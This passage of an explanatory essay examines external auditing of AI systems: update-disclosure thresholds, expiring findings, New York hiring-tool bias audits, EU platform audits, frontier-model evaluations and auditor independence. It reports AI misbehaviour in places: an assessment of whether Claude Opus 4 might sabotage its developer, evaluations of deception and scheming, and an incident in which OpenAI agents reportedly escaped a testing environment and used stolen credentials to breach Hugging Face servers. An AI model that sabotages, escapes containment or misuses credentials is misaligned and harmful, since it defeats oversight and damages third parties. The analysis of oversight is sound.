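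Δ = 1 + 5 + 1 = 7 percentage points

If ε is 5 points, the bank has to tell its loan officers. The gain in accuracy also counts towards the total, because an improvement can upset what users have learned to expect. A provider can give some properties more weight than others.

Ferrario and Hatherley's main example is an imaginary system for emergency stroke care. It uses brain scans, the patient's age and other facts to recommend treating the patient on site, transferring them to a specialist centre, or waiting and checking again. Doctors have very little time to decide, so they rely on their past experience with the system.

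After eight months, new software on the hospitals' scanners changes the data the system receives. The provider retrains the model on recent cases and adjusts its decision threshold. Overall performance improves slightly and the system stays in the top level. But it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate stroke scores, and its advice in borderline cases changes more often. Experienced staff soon notice a different pattern of alerts at night.

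Once the changes exceed ε, a banner appears on the screen where doctors see the recommendations. It shows the date of the update and a warning that transfer advice for patients over 75 may differ from before. Doctors can see with one tap which recommendations have changed, for whom and in which direction. Auditors get a much fuller record, including test results.

Without such a notice, it may be impossible to hold anyone to account. Ferrario and Hatherley imagine a case in which the system advises waiting when a patient should have been transferred, and the patient gets worse. The doctor made the decision four days after the update and didn't know that the system now treated elderly patients differently. The provider can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can show that the doctor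 knew about the change.

The proposal would create a record of the provider's notice and the hospital's acknowledgment. If the provider had judged the update too small to mention, that decision would also be on record, and a reviewer could challenge it. These records would make it much easier to establish who knew what. They could also make it too easy to blame the doctor. The doctor may have dismissed the banner in a hurry, and even reading it wouldn't have shown whether the new advice was better for this patient.

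The threshold works only if the profile includes the right properties. If the provider had measured only overall performance, Δ would have been tiny and no banner would have appeared. Ferrario and Hatherley accept that no single method can determine the properties and thresholds, and want providers to document their reasons for choosing them. An outside auditor could check those choices before the system goes into use, ideally after asking doctors which changes would affect how they work.

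### Findings that expire

Auditors can also put limits in their own reports. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that each finding state the assumptions it depends on, and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. For example, an auditor who finds that the bank's network treats men and women alike might say that the finding holds only while:

- the bank's cut-off stays between 18 and 22 per cent;
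- the network's decisions on 10,000 old applications differ from those of the audited version in no more than 5 per cent of cases;
- the gap between men's and women's approval rates stays below 2 percentage points;
- less than a year has passed since the audit.

If one of these conditions fails, the bank can no longer cite the audit as evidence that the network is fair, although it may still be fair. The auditor could set a stricter condition, such as an unchanged hash, but then the finding would lapse every Monday. Some findings can safely last longer. For example, retraining the network won't affect a finding that the application form doesn't ask about religion.

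*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes matching the timing of checks to how quickly things change. Auditors would examine a company's governance and safety culture in depth at regular intervals. Each major release or serious incident would trigger a review. Automated monitoring would run continuously to catch changes that can happen overnight, such as configuration drift or a shift in how an online model answers standard requests.

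Automated monitoring can check only the conditions that someone thought to write down. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o could have satisfied every condition based on the company's launch evaluations, because none of those evaluations measured sycophancy. A review after the release might have missed the problem too if it had used the same tests. Reviews after incidents are therefore necessary even when the recorded conditions still hold.

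Validity conditions would be especially useful for general-purpose language models. As Schnurr notes, a general-purpose system usually has no initial conformity assessment, so there is no baseline for judging whether a later change is substantial. An audit that states its validity conditions would provide that baseline. Someone would still have to publish which findings had lapsed, because copies of old reports stay in circulation.

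### How small changes add up

Suppose the bank runs 10,000 old applications through every new version of its network, and commissions a new audit if an update changes more than 2 per cent of the decisions. Ten updates in a row each change 1 per cent, or 100 decisions, so the bank never commissions a new one. If each update affects different applicants, the tenth version's decisions differ from the audited version's on 1,000 applications, or 10 per cent.

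The total may be smaller, because a later update can reverse an earlier change. If each update changes 1 per cent of the yes-or-no decisions at random, the expected share that differs from the original after n updates is:

(1 − 0.98ⁿ) / 2

After ten updates this is about 9.1 per cent, so chance reversals hardly reduce the total. If the bank had instead compared every version with the audited one, and set the limit at 5 per cent, it would have commissioned a new audit at around the sixth update. The comparison requires only a record of the audited version's decisions on the same 10,000 applications.

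Even if only 10 per cent of decisions change overall, the share can be much larger for one group. If 2,000 of the applications came from people under 25 and all 1,000 changed decisions were among them, half of that group would get a different answer.

The schemes differ in how well they guard against this:

| Scheme | Point of comparison | How changes could still add up |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial modification (EU) | The assessment before sale | The provider may judge each update separately and find each one minor |
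| Monitoring after sale (EU) | The Act's requirements | The system may change a great deal while still meeting them |
| Change control plan (US) | The criteria in the plan, which for Fibresolve included the previous version's results for groups of patients | Each version may be slightly worse than the last for one group |
| Disclosure rule of Ferrario and Hatherley | The version first put into use | Individual outputs may change while the measured properties stay the same |
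| Validity conditions in *Frontier AI Auditing* | Whatever the auditor specifies | The auditor may limit the size of each update but not the total |

Using the previous version as the benchmark can let small losses add up, because *non-inferior* usually means worse by no more than a set margin. If the margin were 2 percentage points, five updates could reduce a device's sensitivity for one group by 10 points. If that group made up a tenth of the patients with the disease, overall sensitivity would fall by only 1 point, which might still meet the original target. The developer could prevent this by also setting a fixed sensitivity target for each group.

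Ferrario and Hatherley's rule compares every update with the original model, but only on the properties in the profile. If an update made the bank refuse 200 people it would previously have accepted, and accept 200 similar people it would have refused, the model's accuracy and approval rates might not change. The bank could detect this by adding the share of changed decisions to the profile.

The original version can also be the wrong benchmark for users. Suppose updates gradually raise the stroke system's transfer rate for elderly patients from 20 to 30 per cent, and the provider tells doctors. The next update brings the rate back to 20. The distance from the original is zero, so the rule doesn't require a notice, although doctors have just seen the largest single change so far. When deciding whether to notify users, the new version should be compared with the one they last learned about.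 When deciding whether an auditor's findings still apply, it should be compared with the one the auditor examined. The bank shouldn't be able to reset the auditor's benchmark just because an update has passed, or the rule would again compare each version only with the previous one.

A new audit doesn't always have to start from the beginning. Schnurr cites EU guidance on product rules under which a manufacturer needn't repeat tests of anything a modification doesn't affect. This works well if the bank changes only its cut-off, because the auditor can keep the findings about the network's estimates and recheck who gets a loan. It is riskier after retraining, which can alter every parameter. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, and the model then misbehaved on subjects other than programming. An auditor who retested only its programming would have missed this, so even a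 partial audit of a retrained language model should include tests on subjects unrelated to the retraining.

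## What have outside audits achieved so far?

The audits that laws and courts have required so far mostly measure how a system treats people, or check whether its owner follows the rules. Few look inside a model, and most barely cover updates. The bias audits of hiring software in New York City are the best documented, because researchers and a state official have since checked the auditors' work.

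### Hiring software in New York

New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms when its Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. The law covers software that scores, ranks or classifies applicants for jobs or promotions. Mayuga (2025), then head of the city agency that enforces the law, told the City Council that employers may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

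The auditor's main task is to calculate an *impact ratio* for each sex and each racial or ethnic group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most successful group

If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the "four-fifths rule". Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied and can keep using the tool unless another law forbids it.

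This calculation requires only a table of past applicants and what happened to them. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules let the auditor, or a future standards body, decide how auditors get access to a tool and what evidence they collect. Most employers lease their tools from vendors, so neither the employer nor its auditor usually sees the training data or the workings of the model. An auditor who receives only past results has even less than black-box access, because they can't submit test applications.

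For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, as a job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies can use the same software in different ways, and only one of them needs an audit. The employer decides whether its own use meets any of these conditions. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer is exempt, is breaking the law, or has put the report somewhere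 hard to find. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*.

Only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios, about 2 per cent, were below 0.8. This looked reassuring, but employers had good reason to publish only favourable audits, because a low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. A lawsuit might cost far more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 per violation per day. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. These claims are hearsay, and the auditors sell audits, but they are also most likely to know.

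Results looked worse in a larger collection of audits. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours gathering every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. The two findings are compatible, since each audit contains many ratios and a single one below 0.8 is enough to include the audit in the 53 per cent.

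Many of the ratios were also unreliable. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and the calculation simply left those applicants out. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference this could make. Suppose the tool advanced *s* of the *n* applicants known to be women, and the sex of another *x* applicants is unknown. If all *x* were women, the selection rate for women would be between:

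s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

In the example above, 40 of 100 women advanced. With another 25 applicants of unknown sex, the rate for women could be anywhere from 32 to 52 per cent. Dividing by the men's rate of 50 per cent gives an impact ratio between 0.64 and 1.04, where the audit would report 0.8. On this worst-case assumption, 70 per cent of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might have been below 0.8. On the more plausible assumption that the unknown applicants were spread across the groups in the same way as the known ones, the figure would be 28 per cent.

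Some audits had little connection with the tool's real effects. About one report in six used test data instead of records of real applicants, and some of these used a random number function to generate the applicants' scores. The law also lets auditors pool records from several employers that use the same tool, so a company can publish an audit that includes hardly any of its own applicants. This is a serious flaw because employers, like the bank, choose their own cut-offs and can get different results from the same model.

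### A yearly audit that ignores versions

Annual audits should show how a tool changes over time. But Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 in the collection. Some of the new reports seemed to use data from the same period as the old ones, so they provided no information about the year in between.

Even with fresh data, a reader usually couldn't interpret a change in the ratios, because the reports lacked version numbers or any other sign of whether the vendor had substantially altered the tool. If the ratio for women fell from 0.9 to 0.75, the vendor might have retrained the model, or different women might have applied. Several employers and auditors also posted the new report at the same web address as the old one, which erased the figures needed for comparison. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require version numbers,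 permanent copies and a central public collection.

The law's one-year limit is not tied to model updates either. A vendor could retrain its model the day after an audit, and employers could still rely on that audit for the next year. Local Law 144 therefore addresses neither inherent nor evolving opacity. At best, applicants learn how a tool treated large groups of people in the past.

The law has had some effect on employers. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. Nobody knows whether this was good for applicants, because the law doesn't require employers to measure the bias of the people who read applications instead.

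### Who checked the audits?

The city agency did little with the reports. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, examined the agency's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the agency reviewed 32 published bias audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and identified at least 17 potential problems. The agency had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

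The agency was also waiting for complaints that were unlikely to reach it. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline about hiring tools, three-quarters of their test calls went to the wrong place. In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law.

The agency had the published reports, and the Comptroller found the problems by reading them more carefully. None of these failures came from the difficulty of understanding machine learning. The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including training its staff and, where appropriate, interviewing employers and asking for demonstrations of their tools.

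The agency has since become better equipped to do so. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, reports that the agency has more money and staff, a new research division and a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement, who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. These changes don't yet show that hiring has become fairer.

The Comptroller has less power over the city's own use of AI, where it can only recommend changes. It did follow up on its 2023 recommendations, which most auditors of AI don't do. According to City & State (2026), the follow-up audit found that the city had only partly implemented them. The city had set up a steering committee and begun to assess the risks of its tools, but some of the assessments were voluntary, and it relied on its agencies to report which AI systems they used.

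### Audits of platforms and governments in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives auditors much broader access. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes that since 2024 the Act has required yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The platform pays the auditor and must give it access to relevant data and premises. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. After either of the last two, the platform has one month to set out how it will follow the recommendations or justify not doing so.

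A company that rejects a criticism has to explain itself, which Bovens would recognise as the beginnings of accountability. The Act also covers some updates, since platforms must assess the risks of their services every year and before launching a feature likely to affect those risks critically. An auditor can check, for example, whether a company did this before a major change to its video recommendation system. But the audit concerns the company's legal duties, which it can fulfil without anyone being able to say why the system recommended a particular video.

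The first audit reports became public in late 2024, too late to have prompted the investigation that led to the Act's first fine. In December 2025, the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million after an investigation it had opened two years earlier. An audit may help a regulator decide what to investigate, but the Commission could demand information and impose a penalty without one.

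Government algorithms can have an auditor that the agency using them neither chooses nor pays. In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit, an independent state body, examined nine algorithms used by the Dutch government. It judged them on governance, data and model, privacy, computer controls and ethics. Three met all its basic requirements. One of the other six was a system that predicted where crime was likely to occur, which the police had not checked for bias.

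The auditors didn't need to explain any prediction to find that the police had not checked the algorithm for bias. The computer controls they examined include how an organisation manages changes to its software, so the audit covered updates to some extent. Good controls show who approved a change and whether anyone tested it first, but not why the new version gives a different prediction for the same street. The Court of Audit reports to parliament and can't order an agency to switch off an algorithm, so the audit's effect depends on how ministers and members of parliament respond.

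### Repeated checks on Meta's adverts

A lawsuit in the United States led to a better way of overseeing a system that keeps changing. In June 2022, the Department of Justice accused Meta of discriminating in how it delivered housing adverts on Facebook and Instagram. Advertisers decided who was eligible to see an advert, and Meta's software then chose which of those people saw it. Under a settlement, Meta gave up one of its targeting tools for housing adverts and built a system to narrow the gap between the eligible audience and the actual one.

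If women make up half the people eligible to see an advert for a flat but 56 per cent of those who see it, the gap by sex is 6 percentage points. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep that gap to 10 points or less for 91.7 per cent of the adverts covered, and the gap by estimated race or ethnicity to 10 points or less for 81 per cent.

Guidehouse, an outside consultancy, was to verify the results on a continuing basis. Meta had to provide any information Guidehouse needed to do so, and a federal court would settle disputes about what Meta had to disclose. Under the settlement, the court would supervise the arrangement until June 2026.

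This design avoids the main weakness of the New York audits. The target applies to what the system does in each period, so the reviewer can tell whether the adverts are reaching the right mix of people however often Meta retrains its models. An update that widened the gap would show up in the next set of figures. The reviewer also had a fixed standard to apply and could go to court, whereas an auditor under Local Law 144 reports a ratio that no one is required to improve.

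The reviewer wouldn't learn why an update had widened the gap, so the check reduces neither inherent nor update opacity. It also covers only the measures the parties agreed on. An advert could reach the right proportion of women overall and still miss older women, and up to 8.3 per cent of the adverts could have a larger gap by sex without breaching the target. The approach works for advertising because discrimination in delivery is fairly easy to measure. It would be much harder to write such a target for a chatbot that gives medical advice.

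### Assessments of leading AI models

Most outside assessments of the leading AI models have had no backing from a court or a law. *Frontier AI Auditing* surveyed the practice as of December 2025 and concluded that nothing yet met its demanding definition of auditing. Participation was voluntary, and only a few developers took part. Most evaluators could only send queries to a model, often with no more access than an ordinary customer. A few, mainly government institutes, had also seen internal documents or a model's written reasoning.

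The assessments focused on what models could do and, increasingly, on tendencies such as deceiving people. Far fewer examined the safeguards around the model or how the company made safety decisions. Published accounts often omitted the methods, and some didn't name the evaluators, so nobody else could ask them questions.

Nearly all the assessments were also one-off snapshots. Companies frequently updated their systems without giving outsiders a chance to reassess the risk.

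Some reviews were more thorough. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. They were independent of each other and had plenty of expertise, though a competitor has reasons to find fault, or to go easy in the hope of the same treatment. Outside experts also reviewed OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download. Such models are a special case because the developer can't withdraw or repair the copies people already have.

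*Frontier AI Auditing* counts METR's review of an Anthropic risk report as one of the first audits to reach AAL-1, the lowest of its four assurance levels. Anthropic had examined whether its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work or otherwise act against its interests in ways that could lead to a catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. METR read the report without the redactions in the public version and published its own assessment in October 2025. It agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence.

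METR's review was more useful than a simple pass or fail because readers could accept the conclusion and still see which parts of the case were weak, and Anthropic could strengthen those parts in its next report. But METR was checking Anthropic's argument, so it depended heavily on the evidence Anthropic had collected. It could point out a gap in the reasoning more easily than a fact Anthropic had missed.

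The review barely addressed inherent opacity, because a case that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe can rest on the model's capabilities and how closely people monitor it. It also did not cover updates. Anthropic had released a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, about a month before the review appeared.

Some evaluators gained better access during 2026, which may help them audit updates. METR tested four companies' internal models and was no longer limited to models already on sale. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI may be able to watch a model change and ask the engineers what they did. These arrangements are too new to have much of a record, and they still depend on the companies' consent.

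### Can an audit make things worse?

A poor audit may do harm as well as waste money. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns of *audit-washing*, in which a company gets credit for an audit that was too weak to detect its problems or that changed nothing. The public and regulators might then worry less about a harmful system than if nobody had audited it.

The US Federal Trade Commission often requires companies that have violated people's privacy to get an outside assessment of their privacy programmes. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against the company over its services several times during the same period. These assessments check whether a company meets its own goals, which it can do while breaking the law if the goals are modest.

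The New York bias audits are the clearest evidence for the charge in hiring. Gerchick and colleagues describe an audit that relied entirely on test data and displayed every result in green, for "clear". One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". Another auditor declared that tools met its standards even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. When the law took effect, some news reports said companies would have to prove their software wasn't racist or sexist, which the law has never required.

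It is less clear how many people these audits misled. The students in Wright and colleagues' study had great trouble finding the reports, and few real applicants would try as hard. Employers choosing a tool are a more likely audience, and a vendor's claim of a clean audit might well persuade them. However, Gerchick and colleagues could expose the random scores and missing data only because the law had forced employers to post their audits. A weak audit is harder to discredit if it stays secret, although it is also less useful to the company as publicity.

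In the German Marshall Fund's main case study, by contrast, the auditors were tough. Facebook, as Meta was then called, commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018 after pressure from Congress and campaigners. In their 89-page final report in 2020, the auditors criticised the company's handling of hate speech and election misinformation, and called its decision to leave up certain posts by President Trump a significant setback for civil rights. Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, replied that the company would adopt more of the auditors' proposals but not all of them, and nobody could force it to adopt them.

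This audit embarrassed Meta so much that calling it a whitewash seems unfair. Meta could still present it as evidence that it took civil rights seriously, while choosing which criticisms to act on. Over its housing adverts, by contrast, the company faced numerical targets, a deadline and a judge. This difference in what Meta was required to do had little to do with how well either set of reviewers understood its algorithms.

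This criticism is harder to apply to METR's review of Anthropic, because METR published its disagreements along with its conclusion. But even a careful audit can give false reassurance if people apply it to a later model. Someone who remembers only that an outside expert rated the risk from Claude as very low may assume the rating applies to every later Claude model.

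## What makes an auditor trustworthy?

A refused loan applicant can't check how the bank's model works or whether an auditor examined it properly. De Laat argues for confidential inspection, which would leave the applicant depending on an auditor whose evidence is secret and whose methods take years to learn. If the applicant can't tell a good auditor from a bad one, an audit only means having to trust a stranger instead of the bank.

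The philosopher Alvin Goldman examined this problem in a 2001 article, *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree, when the novice knows too little to judge the question directly. The article lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's;
- whether other experts agree with them;
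- what people who assess experts think of them, including through degrees and licences;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- the experts' track records.

### Applying Goldman's list to AI auditors

A layperson usually can't tell whether a technical claim is true, but can often notice whether an expert answers an objection or ignores it. METR gave readers this opportunity by publishing its doubts about Anthropic's argument in its review of the company's risk report. Most audits have no opponent to point out what the auditor missed. Goldman also admits that a quick, fluent answer may show only skill at debating.

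Agreement among auditors, like agreement among models, counts for less if their errors aren't independent. Suppose an applicant thinks it equally likely that the bank's network does or doesn't treat men and women alike. Auditors report equal treatment 80 per cent of the time when it is true, and 30 per cent of the time when it is false. If one auditor reports equal treatment, the odds that it is true are:

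0.8 / 0.3 ≈ 2.7 to 1, or 73 per cent

If a second auditor makes an independent examination and agrees, the odds become:

(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 7.1 to 1, or 88 per cent

But if the second auditor would have repeated whatever the first one said, the applicant should stay at 73 per cent. The second report also adds less if the bank gave both auditors the same incomplete records.

Reports on different questions don't confirm each other. OpenAI's pilot involves four organisations, but each has its own subject. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's plans for METR to look for misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) and for Goodfire to analyse models' internals. If all four reports were favourable, the public would have only one organisation's opinion on each question, and every opinion would rest partly on information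 from OpenAI.

Credentials help a layperson only if the people who award them know what good work looks like. Krywko reports that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit, so a certificate is currently weak evidence that its holder would find a hidden fault.

Interests are easier for a layperson to judge, since anyone can see why an auditor might go easy on a client. Auditors also have interests that don't depend on a particular client. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists among its authors staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AVERI, a non-profit led by Miles Brundage, the paper's corresponding author. These organisations would probably gain work or influence if companies adopted the paper's proposal. That is a reason to want a second opinion on how much audits can achieve, though it doesn't make the paper's arguments wrong.

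Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Few people can calculate when the next solar eclipse will happen, but anyone can see on the day whether an astronomer was right. Novices can check auditors' claims about particular faults in the same way. If an auditor predicts that the bank's network will refuse reliable borrowers from one district, later loans to similar people could show whether the auditor was right.

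Claims about rare disasters are much harder to check. Suppose an auditor puts the yearly risk of a catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and the true risk is 2 per cent. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is 99.5 per cent on the auditor's figure and 90.4 per cent on the true one, so five such years would be only weak evidence against a risk twenty times the auditor's estimate. Retraining makes checking harder still, because success with one version may not carry over to the next.

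### Who is qualified?

The mathematician Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs to match the development team's expertise in every role. He argues that a team can't audit a job that none of its members has done. At the bank, this might mean having someone who knows lending law, someone who has trained networks and someone who has maintained the software around them.

Few organisations could fill every role in an audit of a leading AI company, so *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that auditors hire subcontractors or form consortia. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that people who test models and people who examine a company's controls have different skills, and neither group is automatically qualified to assess the whole system. For example, a tester who can find a hidden trigger in a model may not be able to tell whether board minutes are complete.

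The usual safeguard is accreditation by a recognised body, which confirms an auditor's competence and can withdraw its approval. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes several tiers of certificate, with endorsements for particular specialities. An endorsement in discrimination testing, for instance, wouldn't qualify an auditor to assess a company's defences against hackers.

However, accreditation may confirm only that auditors follow an accepted procedure, which could itself be poor. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know are notoriously difficult to construct. An accrediting body could partly avoid this problem by giving candidates models with planted faults, as researchers do in auditing games. It could also include some sound models, so that candidates couldn't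 pass by reporting faults in every model. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so passing should be only a minimum requirement.

### Who pays, and who gets hired next?

An auditor who wants the bank's business again next year has a reason to give it a good report. The bank can also shop around. If five auditors each had a 30 per cent chance of approving its network, and their verdicts were independent, the chance that at least one would approve is:

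1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

The bank could publish only that report. Similarly, some clients of New York's hiring auditors reportedly paid for an audit and didn't post it. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard terms of engagement to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships. A public register of every audit a company commissions would also help, because it would include abandoned audits.

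Some auditors refuse payment from the companies they audit. AVERI audited Google DeepMind without compensation, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), and has a policy of refusing cash from frontier AI companies and their executives. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but someone else has to pay AVERI's staff, and donors can have their own views about AI. Donations would also have to grow a great deal to fund yearly audits that cost $1 million or more each.

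Auditors would also depend less on the companies they examine if every company paid into a common fund, and a public body chose the auditors and paid them from it. The companies would still bear the cost, but a company couldn't reward a lenient auditor or replace a strict one.

A company can offer an auditor more than payment. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's role in the pilot looks a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but under the usual classification this arrangement makes it closer to a second-party auditor than an independent one. It may still do valuable work on interpretability.

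Auditors may also have worked for the company before, or may hope to work there later. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes *cooling-off periods*, which would make people wait before moving between AI companies and auditors. People in the field change jobs quickly. Dean Ball, a listed author of that proposal, now works at OpenAI, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped write the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), has since joined Anthropic. Both were writing about policy rather than auditing their future employers, but auditors come from the same small group of experts.

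A long cooling-off period would make it harder to build the well-matched teams that Chiodo wants, because people who have trained a leading model are rare and nearly all of them have worked for a leading company. A better compromise might be a narrower rule, such as one that lets a former OpenAI engineer audit Google immediately but requires a two-year wait before auditing OpenAI.

An auditor also shouldn't check their own work. Desai gives the example of an evaluator who helped design the safety controls under review. Apollo Research's position at OpenAI is less clear-cut. Before its current assessment, it worked with OpenAI to stress-test training methods meant to stop models from scheming. Testing a method is different from designing it, and the earlier work gave Apollo Research useful knowledge. But a second evaluator without this history would be better placed to judge whether that testing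 missed anything.

### Outside evaluators at company desks

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Companies would have to convince each other and the public that they were slowing down, so Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators within the companies. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have access comparable to its own risk teams' and the right to publish their findings.

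Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that Amodei had called in June for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" of risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Anthropic's arrangement for embedded evaluators is voluntary, though.

Chiodo called Amodei's idea of what was needed "extremely naive". Chiodo argues that evaluators who have a desk at the company and go to its Friday drinks will make friends there and find it harder to criticise their friends' work. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

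This objection is hard to reconcile with Chiodo's other demand, that auditors have access to people above all. Evaluators may need to get to know the engineers to learn which questions to ask, but knowing them well may make evaluators unwilling to ask those questions. A company could reduce this problem by having one team work inside and a second team, with no social ties to the staff, review the first team's evidence and write the conclusions. It could also replace the inside team regularly. Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI and Transluce's six weeks leave little time for close friendships, but also less time for investigation.

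Early evidence from Anthropic is mildly reassuring. In November, METR published a report on how the company was using AI to speed up the development of new models. NPR reported that it raised concerns about AI that builds more powerful AI by itself, and that some people responded by calling for new regulation. METR was evidently still willing to publish findings that could bring Anthropic unwelcome attention. But capture tends to develop slowly, and METR had only had employee-like access for about a month.

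Even an evaluator who isn't captured may have little effect. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions. It recommends that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer and publish the results.

### Who decides what to leave out?

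Amodei wants Anthropic to keep the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from evaluators' reports, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves the right to withhold information in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redactions to become a political and commercial question rather than a technical one.

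Some redaction is necessary, because a report that explained exactly how to steal a model's parameters or get around its safeguards would do harm. But an unfavourable finding often depends on sensitive details. If an evaluator discovers that Anthropic's monitoring misses a certain type of request, describing the gap may help attackers and also embarrass the company. An outsider who sees only that the passage was redacted can't tell whether this was mainly to prevent attacks or to avoid embarrassment.

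Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI are more precise. According to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo Research can then explain how the removal affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them. It calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights. They make it harder for a company to pass off a heavily edited report as a full one, though the reader still doesn't see the missing evidence.

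A stricter rule applies to what OpenAI's employees tell Apollo Research. Apollo Research can publish information based on those conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. If the logs show this, Apollo Research can report it. If the logs are missing and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo Research can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

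This protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, which is reasonable. But it also gives the company the most control when the evidence is weakest, including when records are missing because the company was careless.

*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests publishing a summary or redacted report and giving the full version to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. A regulator with both versions could judge whether the redactions were justified. Without an outside reader like this, the company and the auditor settle disputes over redactions between themselves, and an auditor who wants to be invited back may give way.

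### What staff can tell an auditor

The Transluce and Apollo Research pilots began after a dispute over how OpenAI's employees should talk to outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was its technical contact for the investigation.

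Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other members of its safety staff, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information and violated its policies. It told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it didn't give specific reasons or connect the dismissals with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The company also said in a statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

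Korbak gave a different account. He said OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out their case in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They say that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was working out its policies as it went along. They say Korbak had tried to follow the policies in place at the time, and that close communication was essential for building trust with METR. Balesni, according to the letter, had been discussing commitments to keep AI models monitorable with people at other companies, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material.

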